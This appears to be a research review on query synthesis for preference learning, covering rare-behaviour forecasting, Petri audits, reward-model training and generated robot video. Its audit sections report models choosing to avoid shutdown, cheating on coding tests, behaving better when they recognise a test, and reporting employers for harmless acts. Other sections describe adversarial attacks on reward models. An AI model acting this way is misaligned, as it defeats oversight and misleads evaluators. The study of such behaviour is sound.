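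Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only 1 query in n has at least that probability of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, log(−log Q(n)) falls roughly in a straight line as log n rises. They fit the line to the ten riskiest queries in the sample and extend it to larger n. Suppose 1 query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves as n rises tenfold. If this continues, Q is 10⁻² at 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ at 1 in 100,000. A developer who asked 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly not see the behaviour. Among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect one that produces it about one time in ten.

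In one experiment, a model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that tell an assistant its job. With each prompt, the tested model answered two-option questions in which one option was misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. The advantage was smaller when no prompt in the sample had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a forecast is most needed. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18.

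The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the sample, and Jones and colleagues did not test them under a distribution shift. They see a trade-off with methods that search for failures directly. A search can find a failure too rare ever to come up in use, and it can miss a common one if it covers the wrong queries. A forecast avoids the first problem, but it can be badly wrong if the sample does not reach the dangerous part of the range. The two methods could also be combined, since the riskiest queries in the sample are obvious candidates for human review.

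### Scenarios written by an auditor model

By 2025, language models could construct whole situations for other models to act in. Anthropic's open-source tool *Petri* (2025) automates this. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. A model called the auditor then plays the user, invents the files and software that the tested model can use, and supplies their output. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. Another model, the judge, scores the finished transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user. People then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

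In the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions and five auditors, producing 7,770 transcripts. No team could read them all closely, so what people see depends largely on the judge. They may never see a failure that the judge misses, just as a mistake stays hidden in ReQueST if none of the acquisition functions leads to it.

People still supply most of the ideas. Anthropic found that auditors were not particularly good at inventing scenarios, though they could turn one seed instruction into many variants. These variants can help distinguish between explanations that all fit a single scenario. For example, some models reported their fictional employer to outsiders after finding evidence of wrongdoing, but they sometimes did the same when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. This suggests that the models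 were responding partly to how the story was structured and not to the harm.

Anthropic considers the scores meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on how many scenarios invite a particular behaviour. The scores don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and importance weighting could correct for this only if someone knew how likely each scenario was in such use. Uesato and colleagues knew the probabilities of their tracks and poses because a program generated them from a known distribution, but nobody has such a distribution for the situations in which people will use a language model.

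### When the tested model recognises the scenario

An unrealistic query in ReQueST could confuse the labeller or give the reward model useless training data. In an audit, an unrealistic query can also lead to an underestimate of the risk, because a model that detects an artificial situation may behave better than it would in real use.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of suspicion. Some cues come from the environment, such as inconsistent output from a simulated program, and better construction can remove them. Others come from the task itself, as when a model suddenly receives unusual authority and secret information. Removing these may also remove the temptation the scenario is meant to test.

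For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which the tested model showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic developed the changes from cases where the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, and had no firm evidence of how much they reduced suspicion that the model didn't write down. With the added realism, several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities now came later, among mundane material, and the models overlooked them. A lower score could therefore mean that a model overlooked an opportunity rather than resisted it.

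*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on the tested model's statements. A judge model receives one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and must pick out the audit. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so audits it couldn't distinguish from real use would score 50%. In five scenarios, the tested model had to fix a program that could not pass its tests, and the auditor told it not to change the tests. The average win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented everything and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

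Real materials helped much less when the premise was suspicious. In a scenario where the tested model learned that it would be shut down and could prevent this, the win rate stayed near 0% even with real materials. A more detailed and plausible story raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to that story raised it only to 19.3%.

This is difficult partly because real events can look artificial. When Kissane and colleagues gave the judge pairs of real transcripts, it tended to pick the harmful conversations as the tests. A rare and dangerous situation may therefore look like a test however well the auditor constructs it, and 50% may be unattainable for the scenarios that matter most. Outside audits, the same bias may lead a model to mistake a real emergency for an exercise. In a small check, two Claude models said they suspected a test in about 1% of their replies to harmful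 requests from real users.

Making the audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the programming tasks. This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits of this kind. But a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it isn't being tested, and a win rate of 32.8% is far too low to suggest that level of certainty. The comparison also used only 25 to 30 real transcripts for each measurement, and the same approach did not improve audits of ordinary chat.

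Petri 3.0 goes further in using real materials. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported its release in May and the project's transfer to that nonprofit. According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can run a test with the model's actual system prompt and the software that surrounds it in normal use. This removes many cues from the environment, but the shutdown scenario suggests that it will help less when the task itself reveals that it is a test.

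## Prompts and replies generated to teach a reward model

Generated text is even more common in training than in audits of finished models, because a language model writes the replies that labellers compare. The model writes two replies to a prompt (the text a user would type), and the labeller chooses the better one. A reward model then learns from these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as it does with video clips. The replies are normally just samples of what the model would write anyway. The process becomes query synthesis when the system looks for text because of what the reward model would learn from a label on it.

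A designer can have the system write new prompts, choose or write the pair of replies, or ask the person a different kind of question, such as what they like and why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of prompts and replies as an experimental design problem with a limited labeling budget, and adds that the choice of annotators can also matter.

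Most recent experiments also replace the human labeler with a reward model, another language model or a fixed rule, so researchers can compare many methods at low cost.

### Random pairs are hard to beat

Constructing replies is worthwhile only if sampled ones leave something to learn. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether even careful selection among sampled replies helps. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats

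r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

as the reward of reply y to prompt x. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from the start of training, and β is a constant. A reply therefore has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable.

The active method chose the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The baseline chose pairs at random. Both received the same number of labels, all from reward models or GPT-5 models.

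Active selection did not consistently raise the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, random selection had a higher win rate for all three models tested, with the largest difference being 85% to 66%. Active selection also took 181 seconds per training cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. Oh and colleagues suspect that a modern model's own replies are already varied and relevant enough to learn from.

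Selection did help in runs that were prone to collapse. In one setting, a small model trained on random pairs lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on standard ability tests, though the loss varied enormously across the three runs. The same model kept its ability when trained on actively selected pairs. The experiments covered one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

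A more varied pool of replies gives a selection rule more to choose from. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models from 12 families answer each prompt. An ensemble estimated each reply's reward and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection rule picked two replies. A large language model then scored both from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions, and the reply with the higher average was marked as preferred. The researchers trained a language model and, separately, a reward model on the resulting pairs. The table shows how much each improved on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

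| Rule for choosing the pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two replies that may each be the best (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Suppose replies A, B and C have estimated rewards of 1, 0 and 0.2, with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 1. DeltaUCB chooses A and C, because A's reward could be as high as 1.2 and C's as low as −0.8. InfoMax chooses B and C, because the chance that B wins could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.73, the widest range of any pair. Melikidze and colleagues think that large reward gaps work better because the labels are less noisy. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs outperformed versions trained on 60,000 random pairs.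 The reward model improved more gradually and needed about 40,000.

DeltaQwen uses no labels. It assumes that a reply from a model with 32 billion parameters is better than one from a model with 0.6 billion. The language model improved most under this rule, and since nobody had judged the replies, it must have learned mainly from the contrast between them. The rule did far worse than random pairs for the reward model, which is meant to predict judgements.

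The method that Oh and colleagues tested also favoured large gaps, but it could only choose among replies from one small model, and it measured the gap using that model's implicit reward. Its pairs probably differed much less in quality. Better selection rules may also exist. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that standard experimental design criteria do not suit comparisons, and report that their methods learn more from the same number of labels on real preference data.

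*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has the largest reported reduction in labels. It matched the result of standard training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Its method uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which replies to compare, but it also updates both models after every 64 prompts and always compares the language model's latest replies, so the tenfold reduction can't be attributed to selection alone. The paper's thousandfold reduction is an extrapolation to a million labels. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided every label and also judged the final replies, so the result has the same limitation as ReQueST's simulations.

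### Rewriting prompts where the replies differ most

Choosing among replies cannot help with a request that is missing from the set of prompts. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, developed a system called eva (Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play), which writes new prompts during training. One round has five steps:

1. The language model writes several replies to each prompt, and a reward model scores them.
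2. The system calculates the gap between the best and worst scores, info(x) = max r(x, y) − min r(x, y).
3. It draws prompts at random, with probabilities proportional to their gaps.
4. A language model rewrites these prompts to make them more demanding or to vary their subject.
5. The model in training answers the new prompts and learns to favour its highest-scoring reply over its lowest-scoring one.

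If three replies to a prompt score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.8. If the replies to another prompt score 0.85, 0.82 and 0.80, the gap is 0.05, and the system is 16 times as likely to rewrite the first prompt. A large gap means that the model can write a good reply but doesn't do so reliably, so it can still learn from that kind of prompt.

The gap is a proxy for regret, the reward that the model loses by not following the best possible policy. Nobody knows the best possible reply, so eva uses the best one it has sampled. This fails when every reply is equally bad, because the gap is then 0 although the regret may be large. For example, eva would write no variants of a dangerous request that the model always handled equally badly.

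Ye and colleagues tested eva on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 10,000 prompts per round. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, one round of ordinary DPO raised the model's win rate from 41.3% to 51.6%. The table shows what a second round added.

| Prompts in the second round | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| High-gap prompts, not rewritten | 55.3% to 56.1% |
| Rewritten prompts, drawn without regard to the gap | 57.5% |
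| Rewritten prompts, drawn in favour of small gaps | 52.3% |
| Rewritten prompts, drawn in favour of large gaps | 60.1% |
| New prompts, mostly written by people | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement came simply from having new prompts. Weighting by the gap added another 2.6 points, and the generated prompts then did as well as human ones. On AlpacaEval, a more general benchmark, the generated prompts raised the result only from 55.0% to 55.4%.

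A fixed reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled everything, so the new prompts only trained the language model to satisfy that reward model. Ye and colleagues warn that eva can generate prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on, which would make it necessary to keep retraining the reward model. The gap would be a poor way to choose which new prompts people should label for that retraining, because it can be large where the reward model is confident and correct. Ensemble disagreement would be a better criterion.

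Generated prompts can also get worse over a long run. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) examines systems in which one model writes problems and is rewarded according to how often another model solves them. Over time, the problem writer exploits this reward by producing artificially complex problems that are useless for learning. In eva, the average prompt complexity, as rated by Gemini 1.5, rose from 2.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale over three rounds. The model was still improving after three rounds, but that may be too few for the problem to appear.

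### Replies that one reward model likes and another doubts

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, generate the replies instead. Their method, Adv-RM, combines two of ReQueST's searches, for high predicted reward and for disagreement between reward models. It trains a language model, the adversary, to write replies that earn

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

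R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from a second reward model. The threshold T(x) is the average R₁ score of ordinary replies to the prompt, and the constant C ensures that a reply below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

The researchers standardised the scores and tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, a reply that both reward models score at 2 earns 2 − 20 = −18, while a reply that the target scores at 0.5 and the second model at −2 earns 0.5 + 20 = 20.5. The reward therefore favours text that the second model scores very badly and the target still rates above average. Without the threshold, the success rate in a simulated test fell from 93% to 0%, presumably because the adversary could then write replies that both models scored badly. With equal weights on the two scores, it fell to 16%. The one-sided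 reward also avoids a problem that Ziegler and colleagues had when they searched for any disagreement between their injury classifiers and often found harmless text.

Adv-RM found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to replies that only repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, to replies without punctuation. Four annotators judged samples of 50 pairs without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial reply above an ordinary one and the annotator judged it worse. The success rates against the three models were 100%, 83% and 79%.

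However, the system labelled the training pairs without human help. It kept only replies that scored above the threshold and on which the reward models disagreed far more than usual. It paired each with an ordinary reply that scored above average and always marked the ordinary reply as better. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

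The retrained reward model was harder to exploit, so a language model could train on it for two to three times as many steps before its replies got worse. The language model's best performance improved only slightly, as did the reward model's score on a standard benchmark, which rose from 83.3 to 84.0. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the adversary's replies were too similar to one another. The procedure took 672 hours of processor time, three times as much as ordinary training. Like ReQueST's disagreement score, the procedure misses mistakes on which the reward models agree.

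### Why automatic labels are weakest on unusual items

A label is most informative when the labels collected so far leave it unclear how to judge the item. An automatic labeller has often learned from similar data, so it is likely to get the same items wrong. Suppose a language model agrees with people on 95% of ordinary pairs and 60% of unusual ones. If each reply in an unusual pair is equally likely to be the better one, the model's label provides 1 − H(0.6) = 0.03 bits about what people prefer. A person who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, about 18 times as much. The model's overall agreement with people would barely reflect this weakness, because unusual pairs are rare.

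Judges can disagree widely on unusual text, such as the attacks found by Adv-RM. For the reward model that accepted gibberish, the attacks' success rate was 83% according to people, 71% according to the language model DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. Part of the difference arises because the language models faced a stricter test, in which they had to prefer the same reply in both orders of presentation. Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that adversarial replies can fool the judges. On the largest reward model, Llama 405B and the annotators gave similar success rates, so a judge that works for one kind of flaw may not work for another.

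In one of Oh and colleagues' training runs, a small model trained against a safety reward model that nobody corrected wrote shorter and shorter replies. They averaged 206 characters at first, and by step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty. Yet the reward model scored the trained model above the original more than 70% of the time. Every new label from this reward model would have reinforced the mistake, which a person would have noticed immediately.

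A fixed rule doesn't share a judge's mistakes, but it can make its own. Adv-RM's rule assumes that a reply is bad if the reward models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation with a known true reward. Among adversarial replies, disagreement and true quality had a correlation of −0.70, so the assumption was reasonable. Among ordinary replies the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. The rule is therefore safest for obvious failures such as gibberish, which people could also label easily. If a reply is strange but excellent, the rule marks it as worse and trains the reward model to penalise it. A designer with a small budget for human labels would do well to spend it on such cases and leave routine comparisons to a program.

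### Edge cases and open questions for real people

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, kept people as the labellers and used a language model to write the questions. They studied three subjects on which people differ: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 questioned each participant for up to five minutes, taking the earlier answers into account, in one of three ways:

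- It wrote edge cases for the person to judge, such as stealing bread from a large corporation to feed one's family.
- It asked general yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health.
- It asked open questions, such as which hobbies the person enjoys and why.

Generating edge cases is the usual form of query synthesis, while the other two formats use questions about the preference itself. People could explain their answers in all three. In the bread example, one participant found stealing to feed a family acceptable but stealing to get back at the corporation wrong, which a yes or no alone would not have shown.

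Afterwards, the participants judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from each person's earlier answers. Its score was the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If it put the chance of "yes" at 0.8 and the person chose "no", it scored 0.2. Li and colleagues measured how much and how quickly this score improved over a prediction made without any questions. The 388 participants included comparison groups who labelled existing articles or described their preferences in a paragraph.

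The best format depended on the subject. For articles, open questions did particularly well, and GPT-4's questions significantly outperformed labels on articles from an existing pool, whether the system picked them at random or for variety. For email addresses, only the edge cases did significantly better than asking nothing. This makes sense because one sentence about a hobby can reveal someone's preferences about hundreds of articles, while people may not think about unusual characters in an address until they see an example. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu". Yes-or-no questions were the most dependable format and did better than written descriptions in every comparison, though not always by a statistically significant margin.

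Participants generally found answering GPT-4 less mentally demanding than writing a description, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. They also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. For articles, they rated their own coverage 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. Constructed questions can thus save effort and raise points people wouldn't have thought to mention. Li and colleagues found no sign that the questioning itself had changed anyone's preferences.

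The groups were small, with 19 to 31 people for each format and subject, all English speakers from the United States. GPT-4 was told to ask the most informative question, but it had no acquisition function to measure whether it had done so. Li and colleagues also did not train a reward model. To train one from such conversations, a designer could have GPT-4 turn each person's answers into labels on many examples, but the labels for cases the person had not discussed would then depend on GPT-4's interpretation.

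Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could take the participants' place. They gave it invented personas, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons or a follower of Kant's ethics, and had it answer the same kinds of questions. The formats that worked well with these simulated people also tended to work well with real ones for articles and email addresses, but the simulation did not predict the human results for the moral questions.

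## Robot trajectories and video generated by large models

Language models can also generate robot trajectories. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to do this for a system that learns rewards from comparisons, aiming to solve two problems. At the start of training, the robot moves almost at random, so the labeller has to compare two equally useless attempts. Later, when one clip is clearly better, the labeller's answer doesn't show which moment made it better.

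### Trajectories written as programs

To provide useful comparisons from the start, the system synthesizes trajectories before reward learning begins. GPT-4o divides the task into three to five phases, such as approaching a door handle, gripping it and pulling, and writes Python code for each. Running the program from different starting positions and with different settings, such as gripper height, produces varied trajectories. The system adds 200 of these to its store before reward learning, then uses pool-based selection to pick pairs from the store by ensemble disagreement.

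Some of the programs fail at the task. In a button-pressing task, a failed attempt may still show the arm approaching the button and pushing near it, which is easy to compare with random movement. The labeller judges these trajectories like any others. An earlier method, RL-SaLLM-F, had a language model write improved trajectories directly as lists of numbers and always marked them as better. It learned slowly at first on the more complex tasks, probably because many of the "improved" trajectories were not better.

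### A small edit that should reverse the preference

To find out which moment mattered, the system makes a slightly worse copy of a preferred trajectory:

1. GPT-4o identifies the steps that explain why the trajectory was better.
2. It changes one of them, for instance by delaying the gripper or moving it slightly to one side, and may smooth the two or three steps before and after.
3. The system discards the copy if the edit is too large. It measures the size by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. Moving the gripper by 0.02 and 0.01 along two axes and opening it by a further 0.1 gives a distance of 0.13.
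4. GPT-4o compares the copy with the original, and the system keeps the pair only if GPT-4o rates the copy as worse.

The original and the copy form a counterfactual pair. In two of the examples, the robot hesitates before grasping a cube or holds it longer before letting go.

Smoothing stops the arm from jumping between positions, but no other step makes the edited movement more feasible. The rest of the trajectory stays as it was, even if the edit would have changed it. If the edit moved the gripper three centimetres to the side just before it closed, a real gripper would miss the cube, yet the later steps would still show the cube rising from the table. Wang and colleagues don't describe replaying the edited actions in the simulator to check them.

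The reward model then trains on the pair with an additional loss:

L = Σ over edited steps of ln(1 + exp(r(s′) − r(s))) + Σ over other steps of (r(s) − r(s′))².

Here s is a state in the preferred trajectory, s′ is the matching state in the copy, and r is the predicted reward. The first sum penalises the model unless it gives each edited step a lower reward than the original step. The second pushes the two rewards to be equal at every other step. The system multiplies L by a weight and adds the result to the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

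The usual penalty depends only on the totals. If an edit changes two steps, and the model rates the original 3 points higher at one but 1 point lower at the other, the original's total is 2 points higher and the usual penalty is only 0.13. The additional loss is 0.05 + 1.31 = 1.36, almost all of it from the step that the model ranks wrongly. If the edit changes only one step, the first sum equals the usual penalty and only gives it more weight. The second sum is then zero, because identical states get identical rewards. The second sum matters only where smoothing has altered neighbouring steps.

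### What the edits added

Wang and colleagues tested the system on six simulated tasks with a robot arm and two with a legged robot. It outperformed four other methods that also used large models as labellers. It did nearly as well as a version in which a program labelled the comparisons using the exact reward, and better than that version at sweeping an object into a target and inserting a peg.

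They tested the separate parts by removing them in two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. Without the trajectories written as programs, the robot learned more slowly at first but reached a similar level. Removing the counterfactual pairs, or just the extra loss, lowered the final success rate considerably. The table shows how closely the learned reward followed the true reward from step to step, measured by R². A perfect match scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

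| Task | Full system | Without the additional loss | Without counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Opening a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |
| Picking up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

For the door and the object, using counterfactual pairs without the additional loss gave worse results than using none. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the reward model information about where the two trajectories differ. The system has this information because it made the edit. With two recorded clips, a person would have to mark the decisive moment.

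Wang and colleagues also transferred policies trained in simulation to a real robot arm. With their method, the arm lifted a block in 7 of 10 attempts and stacked one in 6 of 10, compared with 4 and 2 for one of the other methods. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only ten attempts at each task.

### GPT-4o as the labeller

GPT-4o produced all the preference labels used in training. It judged each pair of trajectories several times from the numbers that describe the movement and several times from selected video frames, and weighted rules combined the answers. Each source misses some differences that the other shows. From the numbers alone, GPT-4o concluded that two attempts to open a door had both succeeded, but the frames showed that only one had. In another pair, the frames of two failed attempts looked alike, but the numbers showed that one arm had moved steadily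 towards the handle.

People took part only in a check of label accuracy, in which human experts labelled 200 pairs from the button task. GPT-4o generally agreed with them more when the two trajectories differed more. This is a concern for counterfactual pairs, which the system makes as similar as possible. GPT-4o also checks its own edits, so the same misjudgement can affect both the editing and the checking, as with automatic labels for text. A person might think a robot was being careful if it held a cube a little longer before letting go.

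Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels cost $80 to $124 per task, while 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000, and that performance is nearly the same. But the "human" performance comes from labels produced by a program with access to the exact reward. People might find many counterfactual pairs hard to judge, because the small edits that isolate the cause for the reward model are easy to overlook.

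### Asking the labeller for a reason

A labeller can also resolve the ambiguity by saying why one clip is better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated scenes with a large cube and a small one. The robot should always handle the larger cube, but during training that cube is always red when the task is picking up and always blue when the task is placing. A reward model that learns to prefer red cubes for picking up fits every answer but fails when the colours are swapped.

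A language model turns the reason for a preference, "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where a neural network represents trajectories. The method splits each trajectory's representation into a part along this direction and a part perpendicular to it. Training requires the part along the direction to explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, the perpendicular part must also contribute the same reward to both trajectories.

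As a simplified example, suppose each clip is described by two coordinates, the first for size and the second for colour, with reward weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The clip with the large red cube is at (2, 1) and the clip with the small blue cube is at (1, −1). The large cube scores higher by 0.8 on size and by 1.2 on colour, so the model gives the correct answer, the large cube, a probability of 0.88. With the colours swapped, the clips are at (2, −1) and (1, 1). The large cube still scores higher by 0.8 on size, but the small cube now scores higher by 1.2 on colour, so the model gives the wrong clip a higher reward. The stricter method penalises the contribution of 1.2 from colour during training, even though the model predicts every training answer correctly.

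The table shows the share of predictions for picking up that were correct after the colours were swapped. The models trained on both tasks, with 1,000 comparisons for each unless stated otherwise.

| Training data | Without reasons | With reasons, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical descriptions of the scene | 60% | 82% |
| The same, with 2,000 comparisons per task | 69% | 91% |
| Camera images, 500 comparisons per task | 17% | 71% |

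For the camera images, the second task was pushing instead of placing. The score of 17% is far below chance, so the reward model was mostly relying on colour. With reasons for only a quarter of the numerical comparisons, the score was still 78%, whereas the less strict version reached only 63% with all the reasons. With four tasks, the stricter version was slightly less accurate at pulling than a model trained without reasons (86% against 91%).

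The opposite colours in the two tasks probably helped. If every large cube in the data were red, the neural network could represent redness along the "larger" direction and still satisfy the training rule. A reason names the feature, but the network has to learn from examples what the name refers to. Hwang and colleagues also generated all the preferences and reasons automatically, whereas reasons given by people may be vague, incomplete or wrong.

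A constructed query could separate the two explanations by showing a large blue cube next to a small red one. But the system would have to select colour as the feature to change. PRIMT's edits change the robot's movements, so they would leave the cubes as they are. Labellers can give a reason for their choice with any recorded pair, and those in Kazantzidis and colleagues' study needed less than a second to do so. The two methods could also be combined by using the reason to choose which feature a generator keeps while it varies the others.

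### Rehearsing robots in generated video

An image generator can make that swap in a photograph of a real scene, and a video model can then predict what the robot would do there. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Google DeepMind, described in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They trained Veo 2, a general video generator, on robot recordings to predict future camera images from the current image and the robot's planned poses. A policy receives the generated images and selects the robot's next movements, and the video model generates the result. After eight seconds, a person decides whether the robot succeeded.

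The researchers compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. In ordinary scenes, the video model ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The researchers then used an image generator to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects for the robot to handle, and recreated the scenes with real objects. The video model correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce performance the least and unfamiliar objects the most. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. With unfamiliar objects, every version did so badly that they were hard to rank.

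The researchers also used generated video to test safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped them select scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, such as a request for "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. In one generated clip, a robot touched a person's hand after being told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors inside. The real robot did the same when the researchers recreated the scenes with props.

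This is close to what query synthesis requires, because a person can judge a dangerous scene that nobody had to create. But Choromanski and colleagues used the human judgements to evaluate policies, not to train a reward model. Both accidents also depended mainly on where the arm went, so a labeller can object to scissors in a closing laptop without seeing whether the screen breaks. The study gives examples of accidents that happened again with props, but it does not report rates of false alarms or missed accidents.

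The images are far clearer than those from the 2022 simulator, in which apples flickered. But contact is still unreliable, especially with small objects, and in one clip a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

### Successes that would not have happened

As of October 2026, video models could still generate clear images of incorrect outcomes. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by giving them the starting image and exact actions from real recordings, then comparing the generated videos with what had happened. The tasks were picking up fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer, and about 40% of the real attempts had failed. In one example, the real gripper missed the fruit but the generated one picked it up. Models could reproduce the arm's movement accurately and still get the object's movement or the outcome wrong. Models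 that predicted well over a short time did not reliably do so in longer videos. Errors can also build up when a policy reacts to the generated images, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that small errors about contact then lead to inconsistent policy rankings and unstable reinforcement learning.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures the problem, using a physics simulator to determine the true outcomes. People judged success in videos generated from 240 sequences of robot actions across 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. For the baseline video model, a linear fit predicts that a policy that never succeeds would be judged successful about 9% of the time. The baseline's estimated success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for an improved model.

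The improved model's average bias was 0.4 points, because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. That is good enough for comparing policies, but a reward model learns from individual clips. If each combination had ten clips, an average error of 7.1 points means at least 17 of the 240 outcomes were wrong.

False successes are especially harmful when real successes are rare. Suppose a video model shows every real success correctly but also shows 10% of failures as successes. If a policy succeeds in 20% of real attempts, 100 clips will contain 20 true successes and 8 false ones, so 29% of the apparent successes are false. If the policy succeeds in only 5% of attempts, about two-thirds are false.

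Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, attribute much of this optimism to training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations. They ran a policy on a real robot, recorded its successes and failures, and retrained the video model on both. The retrained model generated further attempts, and a vision-language model picked out the successes for the policy to learn from. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points, and the researchers credit the generated attempts with an improvement of 11.6%. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) warns that vision-language models can misread generated frames, so this labelling can introduce errors of its own.

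*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) is more encouraging and gives examples in which a video model correctly shows wrong actions failing. Although hand-picked, these examples suggest that the tendency to show wrong actions succeeding comes from particular models and their training data rather than from video generation in general. Recording real failures for training is acceptable when the task is stacking blocks or opening a book. Recording serious accidents would bring back the harm that query synthesis is meant to avoid, unless harmless stand-ins are similar enough to use instead.

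### Why a convincing clip can be worse than a blurred one

Suppose a robot puts a glass down with more than half of its base over the edge of a table. A real glass would fall. If the generated video dissolves into a blur, the labeller can skip the clip and loses only a few seconds. If the video shows the glass standing firmly, the labeller confidently marks the clip as safe. That label is correct for the video, but the reward model learns from it that this is an acceptable place for a glass. A planner that uses the same video model will not predict the fall either.

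The harm from a prediction error in generated video depends on what the reward model scores. If the video shows a gripper holding fruit that the real gripper would have missed, a "good" label on that image is still correct, because the error is in the predicted movement. A reward model that scores single images may therefore still learn the right goal, although the labeller would have approved a plan that fails. When the labeller compares whole clips, the reward model may also give credit to the earlier frames, where the gripper closes beside the fruit.

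Asking more people does not help. A majority vote corrects independent mistakes, but three people who watch the same false video will probably all give the same wrong answer.

Optimising the queries can make false clips more common. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward favours actions that end well in the simulator, even if they do so only because the simulator is wrong. Raising the realism weight will not remove these clips if the video model assigns a high probability to the false outcome.

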